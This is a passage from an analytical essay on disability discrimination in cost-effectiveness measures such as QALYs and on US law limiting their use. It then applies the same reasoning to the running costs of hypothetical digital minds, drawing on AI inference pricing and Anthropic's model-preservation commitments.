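The table applies the five measures to the six ways a disability can lower a patient's priority. "Offsets" means that a measure can compensate for a disadvantage, without removing it, by making the patient's gain count for more. Severity weights do this only for patients ill enough to qualify, and moderate prioritarianism only for those whose lives have been worse than other people's. GRACE does it mainly for gains in quality of life.

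| What counts against the patient | evLYG | Health Years in Total | GRACE | Severity weights | Moderate prioritarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter life expectancy | No | No | Offsets | Offsets | Offsets |
| Lower quality of life after rescue | Removes | Removes | Removes, on some assumptions | Offsets | Offsets, if long-standing |
| Treatment works less well | Only for quality in added years | No | Offsets | Offsets | Offsets |
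| Treatment leaves a disability | Removes, if it saves a life | Depends on assumed health without treatment | No | Offsets | No |
| Treatment costs more | No | No | Offsets | Offsets | Offsets |
| Lower earnings | No | No | Offsets | Offsets | Offsets |

Under any of these measures, a payer can keep lower earnings from affecting the result by leaving wages out of the calculation, as ICER does in its main analysis, but it is harder to leave out the price of an operation.

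Ines's transplant costs £400,000 and Valentina's £220,000, and each provides 20 years in full health, so they cost £20,000 and £11,000 per QALY. Using evLYG raises these figures to about £23,500 and £12,900, while Health Years in Total and GRACE leave them unchanged. A severity weight of 1.7 lowers them to about £11,800 and £6,500. Ines's transplant could then meet a £15,000 threshold that it had failed, but it would still cost 1.8 times as much as Valentina's for the same benefit, and a payer with £440,000 would still save two patients like Valentina before Ines. Moderate prioritarianism gives Ines no extra priority either, because her blood condition has never made her daily life worse.

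Grace's ventilator and carers cost £40,000 a year, and without antibiotics she will die of pneumonia. At her quality weight of 0.55, a severity weight of 1.7 raises the value of each added year from £13,750 to £23,375, so the payer would still refuse the antibiotics if it counted the full cost of her care. If the payer also gave her years a quality weight of 1, each would be worth £42,500, which is £2,500 more than a year of her care costs, and the treatment would pass. A 7 per cent rise in the cost of her care would make it fail again.

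## What United States law forbids

An American payer choosing among these measures would also have to check which ones the law allows. Since 1992, federal officials and Congress have repeatedly limited how public payers may value disabled people's lives. Most of these limits would help Deepak, whose years of life count for less, but not Ines, whose operation costs more.

### Oregon's list

Around 1990 Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance programme for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line. To afford this, it planned to rank treatments and pay for only as many as its budget allowed. A state commission first ranked them by cost-effectiveness, using a telephone survey in which Oregonians rated states of health. The draft placed dental caps above surgery for appendicitis, so the commission gave up the formula. For its final list, the commission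 sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into broad categories, then moved many of them by hand. Oregon would pay for the first 587.

The plan departed from Medicaid's rules, so the state needed federal permission. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it. His department (HHS) objected that the ranking relied substantially on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's, and that this violated the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. It cited the survey and particular rankings. For example, Oregon would fund liver transplants for most people with cirrhosis but not for those whose cirrhosis came from alcohol.

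The refusal applied only to Oregon, and the state could still ration. Oregon removed the survey ratings, and the Clinton administration approved a revised plan in March 1993. HHS had objected to the use of public opinion about life with a disability. People often describe the episode as the federal government rejecting QALYs, but Oregon had dropped its cost-effectiveness formula before the refusal.

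### The Medicare threshold ban

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 restricts the use of QALYs. It created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute to fund comparisons of treatments, and it added section 1182 to the Social Security Act to limit how officials could use the results. Under that section, which the Social Security Administration publishes as *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*, the institute "shall not develop or employ a dollars-per-quality adjusted life year" as a threshold for deciding what care is cost-effective or recommended. The Secretary of Health and Human Services may not use one as a threshold for coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. Both bans also cover any "similar measure that discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability".

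Section 1182 also limits how Medicare may use the institute's research. Medicare may not treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's. But it may consider differences in how well alternative treatments extend life, even when those differences come from a patient's age or disability. If a heart operation added fewer years than a drug for patients who also had lung disease, Medicare could take that into account.

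Another clause protects patients like Beth, who preferred 35 years in full health to 60 years of blindness. Medicare may not use the research to prevent or discourage patients from choosing a treatment based on how they weigh a longer life against disability.

Section 1182 does not bind state Medicaid programmes, the veterans' health service, private insurers or ICER. The words "as a threshold" are also open to interpretation, since a Secretary who read QALY estimates alongside other evidence, with no fixed limit, might not be using a threshold. A limit on dollars per year of life would probably be lawful too, because it would count Deepak's years the same as Valentina's.

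### The Council's case and ICER's reply

Payers outside Medicare could use QALYs, and by 2018 some had started to. New York's Medicaid programme used an ICER assessment when it sought a lower price for a cystic fibrosis drug. The drug-benefit company CVS Caremark offered employers a plan that could exclude new drugs costing more than $100,000 per QALY.

In a 2019 report, the National Council on Disability argued that QALYs place a lower value on treatments that extend the lives of people with chronic illnesses and disabilities, and that people whose insurance refuses the treatment they need become sicker and die younger. If that is right, a low quality weight can contribute to the poor health it is supposed to measure. The Council wanted Congress to stop Medicare and Medicaid from using QALYs.

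ICER replied that the treatments that improve patients' lives most gain the most QALYs, so drugs for people with serious disabilities can score especially well. It had also begun to report equal value of life years gained (evLYG) alongside QALYs, so that a life-extending drug would not look worse because its patients would remain disabled.

ICER's first point is true of Yin, whose surgery prevents paraplegia, but the Council's complaint is about patients like Deepak, who will still be disabled after treatment. ICER concedes much of the Council's case in its second point, since it would hardly need evLYG if QALYs already treated life extension fairly. But the Council's strongest claim, that patients die younger as a result, requires evidence that payers refused treatment because of QALYs, which a low value in an assessment does not provide.

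In *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund disputed a report by the law firm Epstein Becker and argued that using QALYs was unlawful even alongside evLYG. This complaint is plausible if the QALY figure helps to set the price, but much weaker if the payer reads both figures and uses only the evLYG figure.

### Negotiating drug prices

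The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs. The section of the U.S. Code governing these negotiations, *Negotiation and renegotiation process*, directs the Secretary to aim for the lowest price the rules allow and to consider how well each drug works compared with its alternatives, including in disabled people. But the Secretary may not use this evidence in a way that "treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled, or terminally ill individual" as less valuable than extending the life of someone younger, non-disabled or not terminally ill.

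This clause binds only the Secretary and covers only life extension. On its own, it would let Medicare use QALYs for a migraine drug that improves patients' lives without lengthening them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has said it will also check cost-effectiveness measures against section 1182.

The advocacy group PIPC complains that CMS describes the restriction too narrowly, because it mentions life extension but omits the broader wording about the value of a life. The difference matters to Yin, whose operation adds no years. Section 1182 would stop Medicare from testing her surgery against a cost-per-QALY threshold, although its QALY gain is the best argument for funding it. A broad ban can therefore exclude evidence that favours a disabled patient.

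CMS has so far run the negotiations largely through guidance. In 2026 it proposed putting its policies into federal regulations. Families USA (2026), a consumer health organisation, supports the proposal because regulations would give the policies the force of law.

### The 2024 rule on value assessment

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 prohibits disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 HHS added a rule on how those programmes may value treatment. *Value assessment methods* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars organisations that receive HHS funding from using a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people a benefit or service, or to "afford an unequal opportunity" to obtain it. The rule covers the terms on which patients receive treatment as well as whether they receive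 it. It binds state Medicaid agencies and most hospitals, among others.

HHS did not ban the QALY. In explaining its 2024 rule, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities*, the department gives the example of a Medicaid agency reading a study that lists several possible prices for a new drug. The agency may negotiate from a price based on a method that values life extension equally. It could break the rule by using a price based on a method that does not, even though someone else calculated it. Researchers may still use either method.

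Several commenters defended QALYs, arguing that they are only one step in a decision, or that they give more credit to treatments that improve quality of life than a simple count of life-years does. HHS rejected both defences. A payer may not offset its undervaluing of a disabled person's survival by valuing something else more highly. HHS also warned that a composite measure could be unlawful if one part discounts life extension and contributes to the price. This partly supports DREDF's objection to using QALYs and evLYG together.

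Families USA (2024) asked HHS to state that evLYG was allowed. HHS declined to approve or prohibit any method by name, but said that a measure probably complies if it does not discount life extension because of disability. It also took no position on whether quality weights should come from patients or the general public.

Other commenters also wanted HHS to ban measures that discount quality of life. HHS refused because such measures "are often beneficial to persons with disabilities". A state may therefore credit Yin's surgery with 18 QALYs, but it may not cut the value of Deepak's transplant from 20 to 11. The rule requires payers to separate lengthening life from improving it, roughly as evLYG does. Payers still have to work out how to handle treatments that do both, for which evLYG gives its strangest results.

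The rule is still in place. Texas and 16 other states sued in September 2024 to overturn it, mainly because of what HHS had written about gender dysphoria and about providing care in the community. In October 2026 HHS still listed the value-assessment section as part of the rule. It noted two later changes, a proposal on gender dysphoria and a one-year delay to deadlines for accessible websites.

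### The bill for a wider ban

Some members of Congress want to extend section 1182 to every federal health programme. Their bill, H.R. 485, passed the House by 211 votes to 208 in February 2024. According to the Congressional Record, supporters pointed out in the debate that the Democrats' own 2020 platform had promised that nobody would lose coverage because of QALYs, and said nearly 200 advocacy groups wanted Congress to act.

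Most of the dispute was about how far the ban should go. According to Citeline's *House QALY Bill Overreach Threatens Medicare Price Negotiation Program, Democrats Warn*, Democrats on the committee considering the bill wanted to protect some cost-effectiveness tools because they feared the bill would disrupt Medicare's price negotiations. Their worry is reasonable, because the phrase "similar measure" is so vague that a manufacturer could use it to challenge almost any evidence that its drug was poor value. The Senate did not pass the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

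Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, introduced a new version, H.R. 3864, in June 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) would apply the ban to all federal agencies, states, and the private companies that run Medicare and Medicaid plans, starting on 1 January 2027. Officials could not waive it for experiments. It would also require an annual report on how QALYs harm people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, although researchers still dispute whether they do.

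The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. The record from U.S. Congress (2025), updated in March 2026, shows no action since then, although a third supporter joined that month. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Even if it became law, it would ban only measures that discount a life, so a payer could still refuse a treatment because of its price.

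### Prices from abroad

Medicare could end up paying prices that reflect QALYs calculated abroad, even if no American official calculates one. In December 2025 CMS proposed two trials of "most-favoured-nation" pricing, which would tie what Medicare pays for drugs to what other rich countries pay. GLOBE would cover drugs that doctors administer, and GUARD would cover drugs that patients get from a pharmacy. Manufacturers would owe Medicare a rebate when their price exceeded a benchmark calculated from prices abroad, according to Covington's *Trump Administration Announces New CMMI Models* (2025). GLOBE would apply in areas containing a quarter of American postcodes, according to AAMC's *CMS Issues Two Payment Models Aligning Medicare Part B and D Drugs*. CMS proposed to start it on 1 October 2026 (Gaulkin and Kirschenbaum, *MFN Drug Pricing Update*, 2026). Courts blocked an earlier scheme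 from the first Trump administration, and the Biden administration then withdrew it.

The reference countries include the United Kingdom, where the price of a new drug depends heavily on NICE's threshold. If a low quality weight reduces what the NHS will pay for a life-extending drug, it could reduce the American benchmark too. This effect is hard to separate from the other factors that determine foreign prices. Germany, for instance, is also a reference country but doesn't use a cost-per-QALY threshold. The trade deal should also raise British prices, which would raise the benchmark.

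Section 1182 probably doesn't forbid CMS from using foreign prices that were based on QALYs, because a foreign price is not a cost-per-QALY threshold. When HHS explained its 2024 rule, it said that a state is still responsible for a discriminatory calculation if it takes the result from someone else's research. The same reasoning could apply to foreign prices, but the rule binds organisations that receive HHS funding, not CMS. The official summary of H.R. 3864 describes a ban on using "prices that are based on quality-adjusted life years", which seems to cover foreign prices, but the bill itself doesn't mention them.

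A payer that applies a threshold may refuse to cover the drug, while a rebate makes the drug cheaper for Medicare and leaves it available. Under a rebate, disabled patients would lose access only if the manufacturer responded by withdrawing the drug or delaying its launch.

### Whether the law reaches cost

The value-assessment rule would not help Ines, because a state could count her years in full and still refuse her on grounds of cost. The table shows how each measure treats cost.

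| Measure | Whom it binds | What it allows on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of Oregon's plan, 1992 | Oregon | HHS named the cost of procedures and the length of hospital stays as factors the state could consider, if they did not particularly exclude disabled people |
| Section 1182, 2010 | Medicare and the research institute | Medicare may set different copayments according to cost |
| Price negotiation clause, 2022 | The Secretary | The Secretary must consider what a drug costs to develop and make, and what its alternatives cost |
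| Value-assessment rule, 2024 | Organisations that receive HHS money | HHS refused to ban all methods that compare cost with a general measure of health |

The Supreme Court accepted a limit on costly care in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985). To save money, Tennessee had cut the hospital days Medicaid would cover each year from 20 to 14. Among Medicaid patients who went into hospital, 27.4 per cent of disabled people needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8 per cent of others. The Court held unanimously that the limit did not violate section 504, because disabled patients had the same 14 days as everyone else and the law guaranteed them meaningful access to the programme but not equal results.

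In 2020 Tennessee revised its plan for rationing ventilators if Covid-19 overwhelmed its hospitals, after disability organisations complained to the Office for Civil Rights, the part of HHS that enforces section 504. According to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020), hospitals should no longer use "resource-intensity and duration of need on the basis of age or disability" to decide who gets scarce treatment. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2020), one of the groups behind the complaint, noted that the Office had never before addressed resource intensity, meaning how much care a patient needs.

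Utah made a similar change that August and dropped the two criteria altogether, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020). Both states also stopped considering long-term life expectancy and told hospitals not to take a ventilator from a patient who had brought their own, which would protect someone like Grace, who uses one at home. The Office later included the point about resources in its advice on crisis plans, which HHS still publishes. But both states agreed to the changes voluntarily, and the Office closed the complaints without finding that either had broken the law.

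The settlements addressed the same question for ventilators that came up earlier with the patient who needs a double dose of a scarce drug. Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator. A woman with a muscle disease would need it for 20 days. A man without the disease would need it for ten, and another patient will probably need it after him. Treating the woman may save one life where treating the man and then the other patient would save two. Under the revised plans, the hospital is not allowed to give her lower priority for that reason.

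Two law professors took opposing views of such cases in the *Yale Law Journal Forum* in 2020. Samuel Bagenstos argued in *Who Gets the Ventilator?* that plans giving disabled people lower priority because of their existing conditions violated federal law. In his view, a hospital could not call a patient unqualified for treatment because of a disability that didn't stop the treatment from working. He also worried about who makes these decisions, since non-disabled people often underrate life with a disability and disabled people had little say in the plans.

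Govind Persad replied in *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* that hospitals may consider good medical evidence about a patient's chance of survival, life expectancy after treatment and likely use of scarce resources. They may do so even when it puts some disabled patients at a disadvantage, as long as they don't rely on stereotypes. He argued that if hospitals ignored this evidence, more people would die, including some disabled people.

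Persad has the better argument if the hospital knows that the woman needs 20 days and the men need ten each. The two men may have disabilities of their own, and a rule that protects her does nothing for them. But doctors often can't predict precisely how long a patient will need a ventilator. If they assume that a muscle disease means a long stay, the woman could lose her place because of a guess. That risk is a strong reason to require individual evidence, as Persad does, but a weaker reason to forbid hospitals from considering resource use at all.

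HHS moved closer to Bagenstos's position in 2024. In explaining its new section 504 rules, it wrote that giving disabled people lower priority for critical care because of their expected use of resources "can constitute a violation". A patient whose disability makes them slower to respond to a ventilator may be entitled to a longer trial, unless that would fundamentally change the trial. The position has had some support from both parties, since the settlements came under a Republican administration and the rules under a Democratic one.

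The same rules have a separate section on medical treatment, which also covers ordinary care. Hospitals may not refuse treatment because they judge that a disabled patient will be a burden on others. HHS says a hospital would likely violate this rule if it refused surgery to someone with a mobility disability because the extra expense of their aftercare would burden the medical system. A hospital also may not refuse to treat a disabled patient's separate condition if it would treat the same condition in a similar patient without the disability, and needing continuing support does not make a patient dissimilar.

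This rule resembles Kamm's principle of non-linkage between unrelated misfortunes. A hospital that refused Grace antibiotics for pneumonia because of her ventilator would very probably break it. The rule could also protect Ines. Her blood condition doesn't affect her daily life, but the legal definition of disability includes conditions that substantially limit how the blood or organs work. Like Kamm's principle, the rule doesn't protect a patient whose only illness is the expensive one.

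The law is less clear about a payer that sets one limit for everybody. HHS says that refusing to treat a disabled patient because treatment would be a poor use of resources is likely to be discrimination if the organisation would not make the same judgement about a similar patient without a disability. A state that refused every transplant above a fixed cost could say that it applied the same judgement to everyone, as Tennessee did with its 14-day limit.

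Ines could reply that the limit tends to screen out disabled people, and that section 504's regulations allow such a limit only if it is necessary to the programme. She could also ask the state to pay the extra £180,000 as a reasonable modification, which the state must make unless it would fundamentally alter the programme. The state would answer that it can't run Medicaid without spending limits. A court might accept an exception for a few patients with rare blood conditions but still refuse to make the state pay £40,000 a year for each of several thousand people like Grace.

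## What it costs to keep a digital mind running

Grace's ventilator and carers cost £40,000 a year. A digital mind would instead need hardware, energy and upkeep. Its running cost would depend on choices that have no equivalent in Grace's case, such as how fast to run it and how many others share its hardware. So far, the only costs anyone can measure are the prices of AI services, which charge for text and code and are not known to involve minds with welfare.

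### Computation, memory and sharing

Most current AI services run on language models, which produce text in tokens, each a word or part of one. A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. To produce a token, the hardware does about two arithmetic operations for each weight it uses. It also has to read those weights from memory, along with the stored context, which is a record of the conversation so far. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues, writing for the cloud company DigitalOcean, explain that the speed of these reads limits how fast a model can generate text.

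Suppose a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes and each user's context takes up one gigabyte. A chip that Srivastava and colleagues mention can read 8,000 gigabytes a second. With one user, it reads 101 gigabytes per token, so it can produce at most 79 tokens a second. With 50 users, it reads the weights once for all of them and each context separately, which comes to 150 gigabytes. It can do that 53 times a second, producing 2,667 tokens a second across all 50 users. Each user's text arrives a third more slowly, but each token costs 97 per cent less.

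Real hardware behaves similarly. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports test results that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026 for one of Nvidia's newest systems. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 31.9 for each request. With five, it produced 804 tokens a second, or 160.9 for each request. If the system costs the same to operate either way, each token costs 61 times as much with five requests, and each request runs five times as fast. An operator could probably find a better compromise between cost and speed, since five requests leave most of the system's capacity unused.

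Only users of the same model can share the cost of reading its weights. A thousand copies of one digital mind could therefore be much cheaper to run than a thousand minds with different weights. A mind with unique weights would have nobody to share this fixed cost with, much like a patient with an ultra-rare disease.

A mind could also get more expensive to run as it accumulated memories. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, notes that the context grows rapidly when AI agents use tools over many steps, and that whether a system can handle this depends on how it manages its memory. The number of calculations a chip can do is therefore a poor guide to running cost. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them, as well as by calculation speed.

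### Calendar years and subjective years

A digital mind might experience more or less than a year of life in a calendar year. If it lives *s* subjective years per calendar year, at a yearly cost of *C*, then

cost per subjective year = C ÷ s

The table compares Grace with two digital minds, using invented figures.

| | Cost per calendar year | Subjective years per calendar year | Cost per subjective year |
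|---|---|---|---|
| Slow digital mind | £15,000 | 0.25 | £60,000 |
| Grace | £40,000 | 1 | £40,000 |
| Fast digital mind | £400,000 | 20 | £20,000 |

Of the three minds, the fast one costs the most per calendar year but the least per subjective year. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being a longer life brings. That seems right for most of what makes life worth living, though a mind with human friends might also care how many calendar years it shares with them. A payer with an annual budget would still have to find £400,000 this year to run it.

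Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. At first, they expect doubling the speed *s* to roughly double the cost *C*, so the cost per subjective year would hardly change. As speeds approach the limits of the technology, each further increase would cost more.

In the MLCommons results, the cost rises much sooner. Cutting the number of requests sharing the machine from 1,536 to five gives each one 307 times as much of the hardware but makes it only five times as fast. Those are two extreme settings on a machine designed for sharing, so they don't refute a forecast about future hardware. It is also unclear whether the speed at which a model produces tokens has anything to do with how much subjective time it experiences, if it experiences anything.

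### Running, paused and deleted

If Grace's carers switch off her ventilator, she dies. An operator who stops a digital mind can keep its stored state and restart it later, an option that doesn't exist in human care. If the operator deletes the state, nobody can restart the mind.

Suppose a mind that lives at human speed costs £60,000 a year to run and £120 a year to store while paused. If it runs for one month in twelve, the operator pays £5,000 for running and £110 for storage that year. The mind gets a twelfth of a subjective year, so each subjective year costs about £61,300. Pausing cuts the year's bill by more than nine-tenths, but it doesn't make the mind's life cheaper because it only postpones the remaining running costs. Deleting a paused mind would save only the £120 a year for storage, so cost is a much better reason for pausing a mind than for deleting it.

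Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already distinguishes between these states. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) pledges to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic calls this a low-cost first step. It also interviews models about their preferences when it retires them, without promising to act on the answers. Its reasons for these measures include safety, research, users' attachment to particular models and, "most speculatively", the models' welfare.

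Keeping a model in public use is much more expensive. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of doing so "scales roughly linearly" with the number of models it serves, as one would expect if different models can't share the reading of their weights. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the models still in service, says the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones. It retired eight in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.1, which lasted exactly a year. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be running elsewhere.

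Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. The company said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published that February, that it would keep the model available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. It also gave the model a newsletter, because Opus 3 had asked in its interview for a way to keep sharing its "musings and reflections". Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users were fond of it, and did not promise to do the same for other models.

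In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the company's 2025 commitments to preserve its models "steps beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". Readers who discussed the article on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether Anthropic should also restart old models occasionally. One expected this to cost nearly as much as running them all the time. Another replied that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so running an old model once a month would need very little computing. The second reader is probably right about computing, but engineers would still have to keep old software working on new machines.

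Keeping the weights may also preserve less than it seems to. An AI agent that has worked for months has its own stored context, which the promise about weights does not cover. A retired Claude is paused if the mind is the model, but if each agent with its own memories is a separate mind, Anthropic could keep the weights and still lose the agent. Shulman and Bostrom leave open the related question of whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or the same one running twice.

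They also expect economic pressure to make deletion common. An operator could erase an obsolete mind and immediately run a more productive one on the same hardware, whereas a human replacement takes years to grow up. Many digital minds might then have very short lives even though nothing in them had worn out.

### Large models, small models and falling prices

Running costs vary greatly with the size of the model. In early 2026, OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 and $0.40 for the much smaller GPT-5 nano, according to the technology site Live in the Future. A model running all year at 31.9 tokens a second, the slower speed in the MLCommons test, would produce about a billion tokens. At those prices, they would cost about $14,000 from the large model and $400 from the small one, not counting charges for the text the model reads.

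Estimates based on hardware also vary widely. *Economic impact of AI*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running at once on the most advanced models. For agents on cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI, has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, for example, the cheapest way to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

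A digital mind would benefit much less from falling prices than the figures suggest. The cheap answers on the science test came from a newer model, and replacing one mind with another that gets the same score doesn't keep the first one running. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked individual models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the list price of the same model fell by only about 7 per cent a year. Zhu also found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40 per cent a year, entirely because the models on sale had become more capable.

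List prices may fall more slowly than costs, since a company has little reason to cut the price of a model it plans to retire. Hardware is a better guide to costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of models with public weights that attributes about a 1.3-fold annual fall in prices to better hardware and about a 3-fold annual fall to better algorithms. An existing mind could move to the new hardware, but it could use only the algorithms that run the same weights more efficiently, not those that produce a better model.

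Suppose a mind costs £40,000 a year to run. If that cost fell 13-fold each year, it would be about £3,100 after one year. If it fell 1.3-fold each year, it would be about £30,800 after one year and would take almost ten years to reach £3,100.

### Cheaper than a human life?

Shulman and Bostrom think many digital minds will need less income than people to reach the same standard of living. They expect suitable hardware to become much cheaper than supporting a human brain and body. They also point out that housing and transport tend to cost more than their virtual equivalents, and that digital minds need not suffer from disease, pollution or ageing.

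Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the 2020 paper gives little argument for its claim about subsistence and cites no source, referring only to the likely decline in hardware costs. Mathers adds that people who speculate about the future of AI often make the same assumption, and suggests that somebody should check the evidence.

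A year of GPT-5.2's output costs $14,000, which is more than most people in the world live on, while a year of GPT-5 nano's costs $400, which is less than almost anyone lives on. Nobody knows which of the two, if either, is closer in size to a model that could support a humanlike mind, so current prices don't establish whether such a mind would cost more to sustain than a person. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running the most advanced models has risen between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given level of performance has fallen.

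In Shulman and Bostrom's example, one month of human life uses as much energy as ten digital minds use in a year, so each digital mind would have to run on only 1/120 of the human's power. A person's food supplies about 100 watts, which would leave less than one watt for each digital mind. If we also count heating, transport and industry, the world average is roughly 2,400 watts per person, which would leave 20 watts for each digital mind. A modern AI chip can draw 1,000 watts or more, so 50 users sharing one would account for at least 20 watts each. The example is therefore plausible if a humanlike mind needs no more computing than one user of a current model, which nobody has shown.

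Even if digital minds become cheap to run on average, some could remain expensive. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition could push wages down to what the most efficient digital minds need to survive, which might be too little for humans or obsolete digital minds to live on.

### When digital minds might exist

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey covered only computer systems with subjective experience and at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The respondents' median estimate of the probability that such minds are possible in principle was 90 per cent.

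| By the end of | Median probability that digital minds exist |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. They also cite a larger, more representative survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate also gave a 50% chance that AI systems with subjective experience will exist by 2050. It therefore seems less likely that the 2050 figure is due to sampling bias, though the two surveys asked different questions.

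The forecasts are also nearly two years old. Most participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most tasks roughly as well as humans. Rapid progress since then is only a weak reason to expect digital minds sooner, because greater ability is not itself evidence of subjective experience.

Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning, as today's language models do. If the first digital mind is created by 2040, their median estimates suggested that within five years digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Running a billion minds would cost $400 billion a year at $400 each, or $14 trillion at $14,000 each.

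## Whether a cost threshold for continued running would discriminate

Suppose that some digital minds have welfare that matters morally, and that a public fund pays to keep them running. The fund can't afford all of them, so it has to decide which to stop. A health economist might suggest the method health services already use.

### The rule carried over from health care

Let *k* be the most the fund will pay for a year of life in full health, *q* a mind's quality weight and *C* its yearly running cost. The fund keeps the mind running if

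C ≤ k × q

Grace would have to meet this condition if the antibiotics for her pneumonia were free. At a threshold *k* of $50,000, a mind with a weight *q* of 1 can cost up to $50,000 a year, and one with a weight of 0.5 up to $25,000. If a mind lives *s* subjective years in a calendar year, the limit becomes *k* × *q* × *s*.

No health service reapplies its threshold each year to decide whether to keep paying for a person's existing care. Grace's ventilator and carers cost more than the threshold every year, but it affects her only when she needs a new treatment. A fund that applied the rule every year would treat digital minds more harshly than health services treat people, even if it used the same figure for *k*.

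Few authors have connected health rationing or disability with digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom compare protecting humans in a digital economy with supporting elderly and disabled people. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, uses the example of disability benefits to answer another of their arguments. None of them proposes this rule. The rule and most of the arguments for and against it are extensions of the health debate.

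### 510 minds and a million dollars

In this invented example, the fund is responsible for 510 digital minds, all with a quality weight of 1 and living at the same speed. Of these, 500 cost $1,000 a year each to run, and the other ten cost $100,000 each. Running them all would cost $1.5 million a year, but the fund has only $1 million.

| Policy | Average months for a cheap mind | Average months for an expensive mind | Minds that don't run at all | Total years of running | Cost |
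|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run as many minds as possible | 12 | 6 | 5 | 505 | $1,000,000 |
| Threshold of $50,000 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 500 | $500,000 |
| Lottery with equal chances | 8 | 8 | 170 on average | 340 on average | $1,000,000 |
| Run every mind for eight months | 8 | 8 | 0 | 340 | $1,000,000 |
| Run cheap minds all year and expensive minds for six months | 12 | 6 | 0 | 505 | $1,000,000 |

The fund has to design the lottery so that it can't overspend if many expensive minds win. It could run seven expensive minds and 300 cheap ones with probability two-thirds, and six expensive minds and 400 cheap ones with probability one-third. Either result costs exactly $1 million, and every mind has a two in three chance of running. On average, the lottery provides 165 fewer years of running than keeping as many minds as possible.

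If the fund can pause minds, it doesn't need to accept that loss. It can run the cheap minds all year and each expensive mind for six months, which provides the same 505 years as stopping five expensive minds. Running every mind for eight months instead would give the expensive minds less than two more years in total and take 167 years from the cheap ones. The table leaves out the cost of storage, which should be low. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that perhaps 0.1 per cent of the budget for running AIs could reasonably go on storing their states, which would be $1,000 here.

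The threshold makes sense only if the fund has a better use for the $500,000 it leaves unspent. At $50,000 per year of life, that money should buy at least ten years elsewhere, compared with five years for the expensive minds. In a health service, those ten years would go to other patients, but this fund could also create new minds. If a new mind costs $1,000 a year, $500,000 would run 500 of them for a year. If their lives count as much as those of existing minds, the opportunity cost of a year of life is $1,000, and the fund should stop running every mind that costs more.

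One can avoid this conclusion by holding that morality concerns "making people happy, not making happy people", as Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson. On this view, an existing mind loses something if the fund stops it, but minds the fund never creates lose nothing. Shulman and Bostrom find a strict version implausible because it would give people no reason to limit climate change for future generations. But they think a weaker version, which gives existing people some extra weight, may have wider appeal. Health services seldom face this question because they rarely choose between treating a patient and creating a new person.

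### Objections that survive when welfare is equal

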